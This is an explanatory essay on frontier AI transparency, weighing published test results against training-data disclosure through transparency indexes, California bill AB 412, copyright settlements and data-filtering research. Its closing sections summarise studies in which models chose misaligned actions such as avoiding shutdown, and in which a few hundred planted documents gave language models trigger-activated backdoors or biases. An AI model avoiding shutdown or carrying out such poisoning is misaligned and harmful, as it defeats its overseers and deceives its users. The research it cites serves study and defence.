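# Publishing test results or publishing training data: what frontier AI developers should disclose, and how far external testing should be broadened

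## What developers disclose about frontier models today

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Companies that build such models include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. When one of them releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card (also called a model card or model report), which describes how the company tested the model and what safeguards it put in place. These documents have become very long. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, is 319 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong. Its section on training data takes up less than a page, on page 12. The training data section in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 is also shorter than a page, and the sections on crowd workers and usage policy begin on the same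 page, page 10.

Researchers, companies and legislators disagree about whether this imbalance is a problem, partly because they use the same words for different things, so it helps to define a few terms first.

### What there is to disclose, and to whom

Training data means everything a model learns from. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, a scorecard from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), lists the main ways a developer can obtain it: using existing public datasets, crawling the web, collecting what people type into its own products, licensing material from publishers and other owners, paying people to write or label examples, and having another model generate synthetic data. The tasks a developer uses for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives a reward for success, are also training data.

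A capability test measures what a model can do when the tester tries to get the best out of it. Capabilities include passing a bar exam and fixing a bug in a large program, as well as dangerous skills such as breaking into a protected computer network. A safety test measures how the model behaves or how well its safeguards hold, for example whether it refuses to help with a weapon and whether it still refuses when the user disguises the request. A subject such as biology can call for both tests, to find out whether a model knows enough to help an attacker and whether it would do so.

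"Disclosing a test" is also ambiguous, since a developer can publish the result, the method, or the test items (the actual questions and tasks). The method covers the prompts, the tools and computing power available to the model, and how the tester scored its answers. These details can change how a reader should interpret the result. For example, six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised the section on alignment (roughly, whether the model pursues what its developers and users intend) to clarify which tests it had constructed after training. It added that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Publishing the items lets anyone repeat the test, but the questions can then enter the training data of later models, a risk that publishing the method mostly avoids. Some testers therefore keep held-out tests,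 whose questions stay private.

Developers may disclose information to the public, a regulator, or an external evaluator, meaning a government institute, non-profit or contractor that tests the model under a confidentiality agreement. People who argue about "transparency" without saying which audience they mean can easily misunderstand each other. Someone who demands that developers "disclose their training data" might want a public list of websites, a file in a government office, or a week of supervised access for an auditor. A company's worry about its competitors is a strong reason not to publish the list, but a much weaker reason to refuse the auditor supervised access.

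### The GPT-4 precedent

The pattern of long test reports and short data statements goes back at least to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023). OpenAI described the training data only as publicly available material, such as internet data, and material licensed from third parties. Citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of models on this scale, the company said it would give no further details about how it had built the dataset, or about the model's size, architecture, hardware, computing power or training method. It did not specify in that passage which safety implications it meant.

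OpenAI published extensive test results for GPT-4. It reported scores on more than thirty exams written for people, including a simulated bar exam on which GPT-4 scored in the top 10% of test takers and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, in the bottom 10%. It also reported results on standard research benchmarks, including 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects. In a long system card released with the report, OpenAI described risks including bias, disinformation and cybersecurity, and explained how it had asked experts in various fields to try to make the model misbehave.

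OpenAI was more open about train-test overlap than the GPT-4 report's reputation for secrecy suggests. Overlap occurs when test questions appear in the training data, and it can inflate a score because the model may remember the answers. Where GPT-4 had seen some of an exam's questions in training, OpenAI ran the exam again without them and published the lower of the two scores. It found that portions of BIG-bench, a large public benchmark, had accidentally got into the training set, and dropped that benchmark from its results. It also marked the score on a mathematics benchmark as special because it had put part of that benchmark's practice set into the training data. OpenAI published the figures and described its checks, but outsiders could not verify any of this without the data.

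In the report, OpenAI also promised to make further technical details available to "additional third parties" who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. So in 2023 the company already distinguished between the public and a confidential audience, and offered them very different information.

Three years later, a frontier developer's public statement about its training data can still look much the same. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* card describes the data as "a proprietary mix of publicly available information from the internet", along with public and private datasets and synthetic data.

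### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index measured

The fullest measurement of disclosure across companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual scorecard that researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT started in October 2023 with ten companies. Rishi Bommasani, one of its leaders, said in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) that companies in the field were becoming less transparent, and he gave OpenAI as his example.

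*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, scored 13 companies, each on one flagship model, against 100 indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 concern what goes into building the model, such as data and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, its tests and its release; and 36 concern what happens once people use it. Seven companies wrote their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers compiled public information by hand and used an AI agent to find what they had missed. Two team members scored every indicator separately, agreed 89.4% of the time, and settled the rest by discussion. Each company could then contest its marks, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

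A company earns a point for telling the public about a practice, whether the practice is good or bad. Stanford CRFM gave OpenAI one of the 20 points on data for o3, its flagship model at the time, because OpenAI named its web crawler, GPTBot, and explained how website owners can block it. OpenAI's system card described the sources of the data in a single sentence, which listed public information on the internet, information from partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers "provide or generate". The graders gave no point for that sentence because it left the exact methods unclear. Readers cannot tell from it, for instance, whether another model generated any of the data. The criteria were not especially strict. A company could earn the point for data size with a figure rounded to one significant digit, such as 4 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one),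 and the point about payments for licensed data by stating that its contracts forbid it to disclose them.

The average score was 40.69 out of 100, which Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rounds to 41. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the three editions. xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored 14 each. Between them stood the best-known developers: Anthropic with 46, Google with 41, OpenAI with 35 and Meta with 31. (One passage of the paper has 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta, but only the higher figures fit the published average.)

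The scores by topic matter more here than the totals. The table gives the share of available points that IBM and five frontier developers earned on data and tests. "Data acquisition" covers where the data came from, and "data properties" covers its size, make-up and accessibility. "Mitigations" are the safeguards a developer trains into the model.

| Company and model | Data acquisition | Data properties | Capabilities | Risks | Mitigations |
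|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% | 80% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 25% | 0% | 25% | 60% | 80% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 33% | 0% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| OpenAI, o3 | 8% | 0% | 25% | 60% | 80% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 33% | 20% | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 0% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% | 40% | 32% | 37% |

The 13 companies' average scores for data acquisition (31%) and risks (32%) are nearly equal, partly because three companies that are not at the frontier, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, raise the data averages. Without them, averages calculated from the published scores fall to 15% for data acquisition and 6% for data properties. The remaining ten companies still average about a third on capabilities, 22% on risks and 30% on mitigations. Eight of the 13 companies scored zero on data properties, which means that they did not publish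 even the size of their training data.

The other reason is that the headings on tests cover both results and methods. On capabilities, all the companies but Midjourney (12 of 13) published test results when they released the model. Only AI21 Labs and IBM also published the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat the tests, and no company adequately disclosed train-test overlap. The 40% average on capabilities therefore combines nearly universal disclosure of results with very little disclosure of methods.

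Developers publish far fewer test results on risk than on capability. AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI were the only companies to test for risks before release and publish the results at release. As Wan and colleagues point out, a good capability score helps to sell a model, whereas a published risk result could increase a company's liability if the model later harms someone. The common description of frontier developers as open about tests and closed about data thus fits Anthropic and OpenAI well, but it fitted Google and Meta rather badly in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that British lawmakers criticised Google for publishing the Gemini 2.5 model card late, and that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4.

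Most of what the public learns about safety comes from the developers' own testing, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that developers rarely report how their frontier models score on responsible-AI benchmarks, which are shared tests of qualities such as fairness and privacy.

IBM has shown that a company can disclose its training data. It was the only company to describe that data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it, and the only one to give outside bodies such as auditors access to it. But IBM sells to businesses, which have their own reasons to ask what is in a model, and by its own estimate it spent only about $10 million on building an 8-billion-parameter Granite model. Its example therefore doesn't show how much a company at the frontier would lose by disclosing its data.

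Developers can release a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, without fully disclosing its training data. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) reported that Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases in 2026 and found none with the complete data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. A public consortium in Switzerland released its data and training code along with the weights, which the article calls unusual.

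Companies that withheld information often told the researchers why, or at least acknowledged withholding it. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic said that the information is proprietary and that it keeps it private to protect its competitive position and intellectual property. Google said it withheld information about training data because of the danger of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material where a developer will collect it. Wan and colleagues suspect another motive, which neither company gave in these answers. Copyright owners are suing several developers, and a developer being sued has little incentive to list what it copied.

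The Index is less reliable as a record of change, because the test, the companies covered and the way of gathering information all changed between 2024 and 2025. The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, and news coverage has treated the lower 2025 figure as a collapse. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 are new and only nine are unchanged, and several of the revised ones are stricter. Four of the companies were new to the Index, and all four scored below the average. In 2024 every company submitted its own report, and could earn points by publishing information there for the first time. In 2025 six companies did not submit one, and the reports that the researchers wrote for them scored around half as much as the others.

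Some of the decline is still real. Of the nine companies in both editions, seven scored lower, and a few stopped disclosing specific facts they had once published. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training corpus in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens) but not in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming its provider of computing power. These cases are evidence that disclosure declined, but they are little help in estimating by how much.

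The figures are also getting old. On 13 October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still presented the Index's 2025 edition as the latest. By mid-November, when PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* appeared, Anthropic had moved from Claude 4, which the Index covered, to Claude Fable 5.2. Developers now also publish training-data summaries, required by EU and Californian laws, which the Index could not score. In its *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, OpenAI ticked the box for "more than 1 million hours" for both audio and video, and described both in general terms. Training data can directly affect safety. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* attributes part of the model's better alignment to the composition of its pre-training data, the large body of material from which a model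 first learns.

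## The case for publishing test results and keeping training data private

If the make-up of the training data affects how safely a model behaves, as OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra, developers need good reasons to keep it private. Few have set out those reasons in one place. Their policy proposals are mostly about testing, and the arguments for secrecy tend to appear elsewhere, such as in trade associations' letters to legislators.

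Anthropic comes closest to stating the whole position. Its *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) called for outside bodies to test frontier models. *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed that the largest developers publish a system card and a plan for managing severe risks. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) added a public risk report every six months. Developers could redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety or national security, but they would have to note what kind of material they had removed. An outside evaluator with the full text would judge whether they had removed too much.

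None of these proposals would require developers to publish anything about their training data. The idea that good test reports make data disclosure unnecessary is an inference from what Anthropic asks for and what it withholds, not an argument the company makes in the proposals.

The same caution applies to writers outside the companies. *We need to know what's happening with AI*, an essay in the AI policy publication Transformer, lists what experts most often want from developers: concrete results on what models can do, forecasts of coming risks with plans to limit them, and protection for whistleblowers. The list does not include training data, but people who worry mainly about bioweapons may care more about tests without wanting the data kept secret.

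In the 2026 framework, Anthropic also sets a demanding standard for public risk reports. Readers should be able to "reach a similar overall conclusion about the level of risk" as someone who has all the developer's information. If a developer could meet that standard without disclosing its training data, the public would have little safety reason to demand the data, though people might still want it for other reasons, such as copyright.

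### Measuring behaviour directly

The first argument is that tests measure what the model does, which is what people want to know. GPT-4 reportedly learned from about 10 trillion words, according to the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), which would take a person about 76,000 years to read at 250 words a minute, day and night. Software can search a dataset that large, but a search only finds what the data contains. Nobody can work out from the text alone whether the finished model will help a stranger break into a hospital's network if he claims to be the hospital's security manager. The developer also changes the model's behaviour later, through reinforcement learning, refusal training and filters, and a test measures the combined effect of the data and these changes.

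Anthropic proposed in 2024 that testing should have two stages. Developers would first run fast, broad automated tests designed to miss few real problems, even if that meant more false alarms. Where these tests found something, human experts would probably take over and try to bring out the dangerous behaviour. Anthropic compared this regime to safety testing for food, medicine, cars and aircraft. The comparison supports testing but not secrecy about what went into the product, since food manufacturers print their ingredients on the packet and drug regulators inspect factories as well as reading trial results.

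Critics can object that a test covers only the situations that the tester thought of. For example, OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) that an update introduced into its model GPT-4o. Knowing what a model learned from might show testers where to look, and research on how data shapes behaviour offers some support for this. Defenders of the test-based approach can reply that developers should respond to a missed behaviour by improving the test and having more people check it. Transformer similarly suggests that outside experts might have spotted the mistake in OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o.

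This reply is fair, but it shows only that data cannot replace tests, and someone who wants both published can agree with that. The case for keeping the data private therefore has to rest on the harm that disclosure would do.

### Trade secrets

Much of the raw material in a training set is public, so the valuable part is often how the developer chooses sources, filters them, and sets the mix of code, mathematics and conversation. Developers learn which choices work through expensive experiments. A competitor that could see those choices would save most of that expense, and companies might then spend less on the experiments.

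BSA (2026), a trade association for business software companies, made a legal version of this argument in a letter opposing AB 412, a Californian bill on copyrighted training data. California's trade secrets law can protect a "compilation" whose economic value depends on others not knowing it. BSA argued that information about how a developer trains a model and curates its data can qualify, and that it would be perverse for California to penalise a company for keeping it secret. BSA's members include OpenAI, Microsoft and IBM, although IBM is itself open about its training data.

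The public benefits from this secrecy if it keeps companies investing in careful data work, since better data can make models safer as well as more capable. The developer benefits either way, because secrecy protects its lead over competitors. BSA gave no evidence in its letter of how much investment would fall without it.

The best objection is that developers can disclose some facts about their training data without disclosing everything. A competitor would learn a great deal from the exact proportions of a data mix and the code that filtered it, but very little from the dataset's approximate size, its main languages and the names of its largest sources. Most developers withhold even these. Wan and colleagues found that DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which release their models' weights, averaged only 30 out of 100 for overall transparency. These companies seem to think that how they made a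 model is worth protecting even when they give the model away, which could support the trade-secret argument, but fear of lawsuits would explain their secrecy equally well.

The trade-secret argument is a good reason to withhold the detailed recipe, but not an outline. A defender could reply that an expert might reconstruct a good part of the recipe from several harmless-looking facts. That may be true of frequent, detailed disclosures, but the industry doesn't seem to believe it of general summaries. In the same letter, BSA described AB 2013, the California law that requires such summaries, as an attempt to balance transparency and confidentiality, and asked legislators to let it work before adding anything stricter. xAI disagrees and has challenged the law in court.

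### Lawsuits

Under federal copyright law, a court can award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work. At the minimum, infringing a million works would cost $750 million. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital civil liberties non-profit, counted more than 100 copyright lawsuits against AI companies in the United States, most of them over training data. In one of these, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over nearly 500,000 pirated works. Copyright owners could use a list of training data to find out whom to sue, so companies have good reason to fight any law that requires one, or to comply with it as vaguely as they can.

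A requirement to report test results would meet less resistance because many developers already report some of them. Anthropic told an AI working group set up by California's governor that it describes the results of its safety and security tests with each major release. But developers can skip voluntary reporting. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, as Transformer points out. In 2025, Anthropic argued for legislation partly because it would stop companies from withdrawing disclosures that they now make voluntarily. A legislator who can pass only one of the two disclosure requirements might reasonably choose test results.

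But a company's reluctance to disclose something does not show that the public is better off without it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) notes that copyright owners can find out whether a developer used a particular work only by suing, and that many artists cannot afford to sue some of the world's richest companies. Secrecy thus saves the developer money partly by keeping people from discovering claims that may be valid.

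Opponents of AB 412 replied that the bill would create "prelitigation discovery", meaning that a company would have to hand over evidence before anyone had sued it. BSA added that federal judges in California had held training on copyrighted books to be fair use, which is lawful without permission, so developers could face penalties for failing to answer questions about legal conduct. This worry is reasonable, because even a company that wins in court has to pay its lawyers. However, EFF opposed the same bill partly because uncertainty about what is in the data has not stopped copyright owners from suing. If EFF is right, secrecy protects developers less than they suppose, and disclosure would add less to their risk.

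Of the reasons for keeping training data private, the liability argument benefits developers the most and everyone else the least. It would also excuse too much, because published risk results can expose a developer to liability too. If that fear justified withholding training data, it would justify withholding findings of dangerous capabilities, which nobody who wants strong test reporting can accept.

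### Copying by rivals and hostile states

Another argument for secrecy is that a detailed recipe would help others build an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. This may be the safety concern that OpenAI cited without explanation when it withheld details of GPT-4. Building a frontier model also takes skilled staff and enormous numbers of chips, but a government that had both might still waste months on failed experiments that a good account of another developer's data would help it avoid.

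Developers and safety researchers have made related points, but not quite this argument about data. Anthropic's *Charting a path to AI accountability* asks for auditors who can protect intellectual property that "could pose a national security threat if stolen". Anthropic's 2026 framework describes model weights and training infrastructure as targets for sophisticated states, and calls for developers to test how well they protect their "algorithmic secrets". *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a post on LessWrong, calls for more openness but accepts that developers need not share everything, because transparency can conflict with security. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, also on LessWrong, treats who may see algorithmic secrets as one of the main decisions facing any project to build very advanced AI. Extending these points to training data is plausible for the exact data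 mix or a set of reinforcement-learning tasks, but much less so for a list of websites.

Keeping training data secret also leaves other ways to obtain capable models. Anyone can download the weights of models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, and a rival can copy some of a closed model's abilities by training its own model on the closed model's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic wants official channels for reporting distillation. Defenders of secrecy can answer that the most capable models tend to be closed, and that each month before others catch up gives hospitals, banks and governments more time to prepare.

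This argument has the clearest public benefit, because everyone gains if fewer groups can build a dangerous model. It applies to test reports as well as to training data. An account of the prompts and tools a tester used to get a model to design a pathogen could be more useful to a terrorist than a list of every book in the training set. Anthropic would therefore let developers redact dangerous details from any public document, which seems a better rule than keeping one whole category of information private.

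Developers could also release data recipes once they are out of date. *Attaching requirements to model releases has serious*, an Alignment Forum post about how to design transparency rules, suggests a similar approach. It would allow companies a substantial delay before they must disclose, giving them time to decide what to publish and making forced leaks less likely. But outsiders would find it hard to judge how long a recipe takes to go out of date, and a company would always have a reason to ask for a longer delay.

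### Lists that may be impossible to compile

The fullest debate over the feasibility argument concerned AB 412, which Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in February 2025 with support from performers' and artists' groups. As it stood on 28 May 2026, the bill would have required developers to document all the registered copyrighted works they knew they had used, make reasonable efforts to identify any others, and record who owned each one. In CalMatters' record of the legislature, Bauer-Kahan says that the bill doesn't restrict training or require payment, and that it "merely requires developers to let rights holders know".

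EFF called the duty to keep such a list impossible to fulfil. The US Copyright Office has no reliable way to match works with their owners, and nobody can search its records automatically on a large scale. An owner may register a photograph after the developer has checked for it. Publishers can register magazines and photographs in groups, with little information about each item. A single website may hold millions of posts and pictures by unidentifiable people. EFF added in a post that software companies can register proprietary code without making it public, so a developer may have nothing to compare its data with.

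The bill's supporters thought it quite feasible. Transparency Coalition.AI, an advocacy group, told the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee that search companies and others have spent 30 years matching text, images and sound by digital fingerprints, which are short codes computed from a file's distinctive features. It also argued that any competent data engineer keeps records of what goes into a dataset.

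The two sides were largely describing different tasks. EFF was thinking of a developer that starts with billions of items and must find out who owns each. The supporters were thinking of an illustrator who knows what she owns and wants to know whether it is in the dataset, a question that can be answered without a complete registry. Bauer-Kahan agreed in June to narrow the bill along these lines. Under the 30 June version, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 412*, an owner would send the developer a registration number and proof of identity, and the developer would have 30 days to search its records and reply with a list of any matches. Each further day without a reply would count as a separate violation, for which the owner could claim the greater of $1,000 and actual damages, but the developer would first get 30 days' notice to fix the violation.

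BSA still considered the bill unworkable after the main changes. It pointed out that registration numbers almost never appear in training data, and that developers break texts into tokens and process them heavily before training. The objection about numbers has some merit, because a developer needs the work itself, or a fingerprint of it, to search for copies, and the bill would not have required owners to supply a copy suitable for training. But developers could have asked for other information they reasonably needed, and they could have searched the unprocessed files if they had kept them.

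It is uncertain whether companies keep records of their training data. EFF says the information the bill demands often does not exist. The committee quotes an article in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, which cites a 2023 finding that many companies do not document their training data even internally, for fear of discovering personal information or copyrighted material in it. To the extent this is still true, the companies have created part of the difficulty themselves. The lack of documentation also makes the trade-secret argument harder to believe, since a company would presumably document data it considered a valuable secret.

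EFF's better public-interest argument is that such a law would be harder on small developers. Large companies can hire lawyers to deal with it, but a hobbyist who modifies an existing model cannot. EFF argued that an exemption for models trained only on public or developer-owned data would not help much, because nearly every useful system draws on mixed sources. Legislators could meet most of this objection by exempting small developers, as Anthropic does in its own proposals. Anthropic's 2026 framework would apply only to companies that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

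AB 412 did not become law in 2026. The Assembly passed it 45 to 16 in May 2025, and two Senate committees approved narrower versions in June 2026, but the Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill on 13 August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*. Even if EFF was right about the original version, its argument applies only to complete lists of copyrighted works. A developer can report its dataset's size, languages and share of synthetic text without consulting the Copyright Office.

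### The tests this view depends on

Relying on published test results instead of published training data requires good tests, and even a well-documented test is of little use if it measures the wrong thing. Transformer quotes an independent analyst who could not tell from OpenAI's multiple-choice tests whether o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, met the company's own definition of high risk for biological weapons, and who doubted that OpenAI could tell either.

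Developers would also have to report unfavourable results. Anthropic proposes that risk reports give "a representative picture" of what the developer knows about dangerous capabilities, and that the law penalise materially misleading statements. But it would still allow companies to publish summaries, and readers cannot tell from a summary alone what the company left out, so someone outside the company has to compare it with the full report.

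Anthropic wrote in 2024 that its own testing was insufficient because a single private company made all the decisions. Its 2026 framework would require every large developer to engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would read the unredacted reports, use the developer's most capable models, question its staff, and publish a review that includes any disagreements.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has tried something similar. For its pilot assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine the risks from AI agents that they use internally. METR stated that the companies' redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report says otherwise. Readers of an ordinary system card get no such assurance. But the terms of this work still favour the companies. Someone who had just run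 a months-long exercise of this kind complained in *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that evaluators such as METR must justify in advance every piece of information they want to publish.

Even good evaluators may sometimes need to check whether test questions appear in the training data, and none of the arguments for secrecy is a strong reason to stop them from doing so under a confidentiality agreement.

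## The case for disclosing training data as well

An evaluator can check training data for leaked test questions in private, but many people want developers to disclose the data for other reasons. Some have no interest in how the model performs, so even perfect test reports would not help them. Others think nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing what it was trained on.

### People whose work or details are in the data

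A novelist cannot find out from a system card whether a company copied her book to train a model. She could ask the model to recite a chapter, but a failed attempt would not show that the book was left out of the training data, because a model can be trained on a book without memorising it.

*Bartz v. Anthropic* is the best-known case in which authors did find out. The authors Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in 2024 for using unauthorised copies of books to develop Claude (Hamit, 2026, *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5B copyright settlement*). In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, but that Anthropic had violated the authors' rights by storing more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library" (The Indian Express, *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*). Anthropic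 faced damages of up to $150,000 for each work it had wilfully infringed, and agreed to settle for $1.5 billion before the trial.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement on 20 July 2026. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books and pays about $3,000 for each, before legal fees and any share owed to publishers, according to the Associated Press's *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026). Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files it still holds, according to HotHardware's *Judge Approves Historic $1.5 Billion Anthropic AI Copyright Settlement*.

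The public now knows how large the library was and that Anthropic took the books from pirate websites. Authors would struggle to learn either fact from the descriptions developers volunteer. For example, the phrase "publicly available information" in Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 could literally cover a pirated novel on an open website, so an author can't tell whether the data includes books like hers.

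But a list of training data might not have been enough either. Alsup objected to the library rather than to the training itself, and the library held books that Anthropic would not necessarily use for training. A complete list of the training data could therefore have left out many of the pirated files. Authors would have learned more from a short statement of how the company had acquired its books.

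The courts uncovered the facts without a new disclosure law, as opponents of such laws could point out, but the case took two years, and the 482,000 books are a small fraction of the library. Some authors objected that the settlement wrongly excluded copyright owners, and others opted out and are suing Anthropic separately. Authors and publishers had claimed more than 91% of the eligible books by July 2026, which is evidence against the argument that nobody can match works with their owners. Owners evidently come forward when they know what a company holds, though registered books are much easier to match than anonymous posts or photographs.

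People whose personal details are in the data have a similar complaint. A tester can check whether a model will reveal a stranger's address, but not whether the developer has collected it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the developers of Beam, a language model, removed duplicated text, which makes memorisation less likely, and scrubbed sensitive personal information from all their pre-training data. Its description of these steps gives no estimate of how much the filters missed, so readers have to take the result on trust. Publishing the dataset would be a poor remedy, since it would spread the details that people want to keep private. A better one would be a right to ask what a developer holds about them, with a regulator who could check the answer.

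Groups whom the data misrepresents depend less on disclosure, because testers can look for bias in a model's answers. For example, a tester can change only the name on a job application and compare the model's assessments. But this test does not show the cause of any bias, which may be how the training data was filtered. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists cultural bias in content moderation among the known problems of filtering web-scale data. A filter that misclassifies a group's slang as abuse will remove much of the group's own writing, and the model will learn about the group mainly from what other people write. Publishing how much text a filter removed in each language or dialect would expose this problem and reveal very little to competitors.

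### How data decisions affect safety

A test captures the combined effect of everything a developer did to a model, as defenders of test reports argue, but only for the model as it was on the day of the test. Other people may modify the model later, especially if they can download its weights, and whether its safeguards survive may depend on the data it was trained on.

O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models from scratch to study this. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, or weights, and learned from 550 billion tokens. For the strictest version, the researchers removed every document containing two or more terms from a list associated with dangerous biology, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. For a milder version, a second program reviewed some of the flagged documents and put the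 harmless ones back. The researchers then tested the models on biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. They had to clean up the public test first, because always choosing the longest of the four answers would have scored 46%.

The filtered models scored far lower than the unfiltered one on this biology and about the same on general knowledge. In the harder version of the biology test, where a model had to evaluate each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance.

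The most important result for disclosure came from comparing filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that disrupts a model's processing of harmful text. The two worked about equally well on ordinary tests. The researchers then trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia text, which quickly undid the circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of the kind of biology text removed from their original training data, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards could withstand.

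A reader who saw only the ordinary test scores would have thought the two kinds of model equally safe, and would have learned more from a statement that the developer had filtered the data. But the researchers found the difference by running another test, and a tester who is allowed to fine-tune a model could do the same without seeing the data. *Deep Ignorance* is therefore strong evidence that data decisions affect safety, but weaker evidence that outsiders need the data to judge safety.

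Filtering also has limits that only tests reveal. The filtered models could answer the dangerous questions when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, so access to a search tool might undo much of the benefit. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, and researchers do not yet fully understand how a model's training data relates to its capabilities.

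Later work suggests that filtering may become more effective in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens from the training data. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30.

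Training data can affect how a model behaves as well as what it knows. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about AI. They gave each model thousands of scenarios in which an AI assistant could choose an acceptable action or a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. On the main set of scenarios, a model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced this to 31%. Keeping that discussion and adding invented documents about well-behaved AI, which made up about 1% of the data, reduced it to 9%. A gap remained after the ordinary model and the one trained with the invented documents had received the same safety training. When a prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of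 the time and the other 9%.

These results make OpenAI's claim about the pre-training data of GPT-6 Astra more plausible, but they also show that someone who reads only the data can easily misjudge a model. Tice and colleagues trained another model on extra documents about AI behaving badly. Before safety training, it chose the misaligned action 51% of the time, slightly more often than the ordinary model. After safety training, it did so less often than the ordinary model. Anyone judging the finished models by their data alone would probably have picked the wrong one as more dangerous.

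Outsiders need some information about both data and tests to understand a developer's safety claims, and they get very little about data. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering harmful material out of their pre-training data. None gave precise details of what it had removed, how, how much, or how it had checked that the filter worked, although a developer could cover most of this in a page.

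### Poisoned data and hidden traits

Poisoning is a harder problem for testers because the attacker can hide the harmful behaviour. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find it by chance.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 planted documents were enough to give language models of every size they tested a backdoor that made them produce gibberish, while 100 were not. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, came from a project involving the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and others. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the largest learned from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models,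 the 250 documents supplied 0.00016% of the training tokens. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

They did not test whether such backdoors survive realistic safety training. In a separate experiment with a different backdoor, further training on clean text slowly weakened it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied poison that biased models towards one company over its rival. After they trained the models to follow instructions, about 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model and under 15% in a model about 11 times larger.

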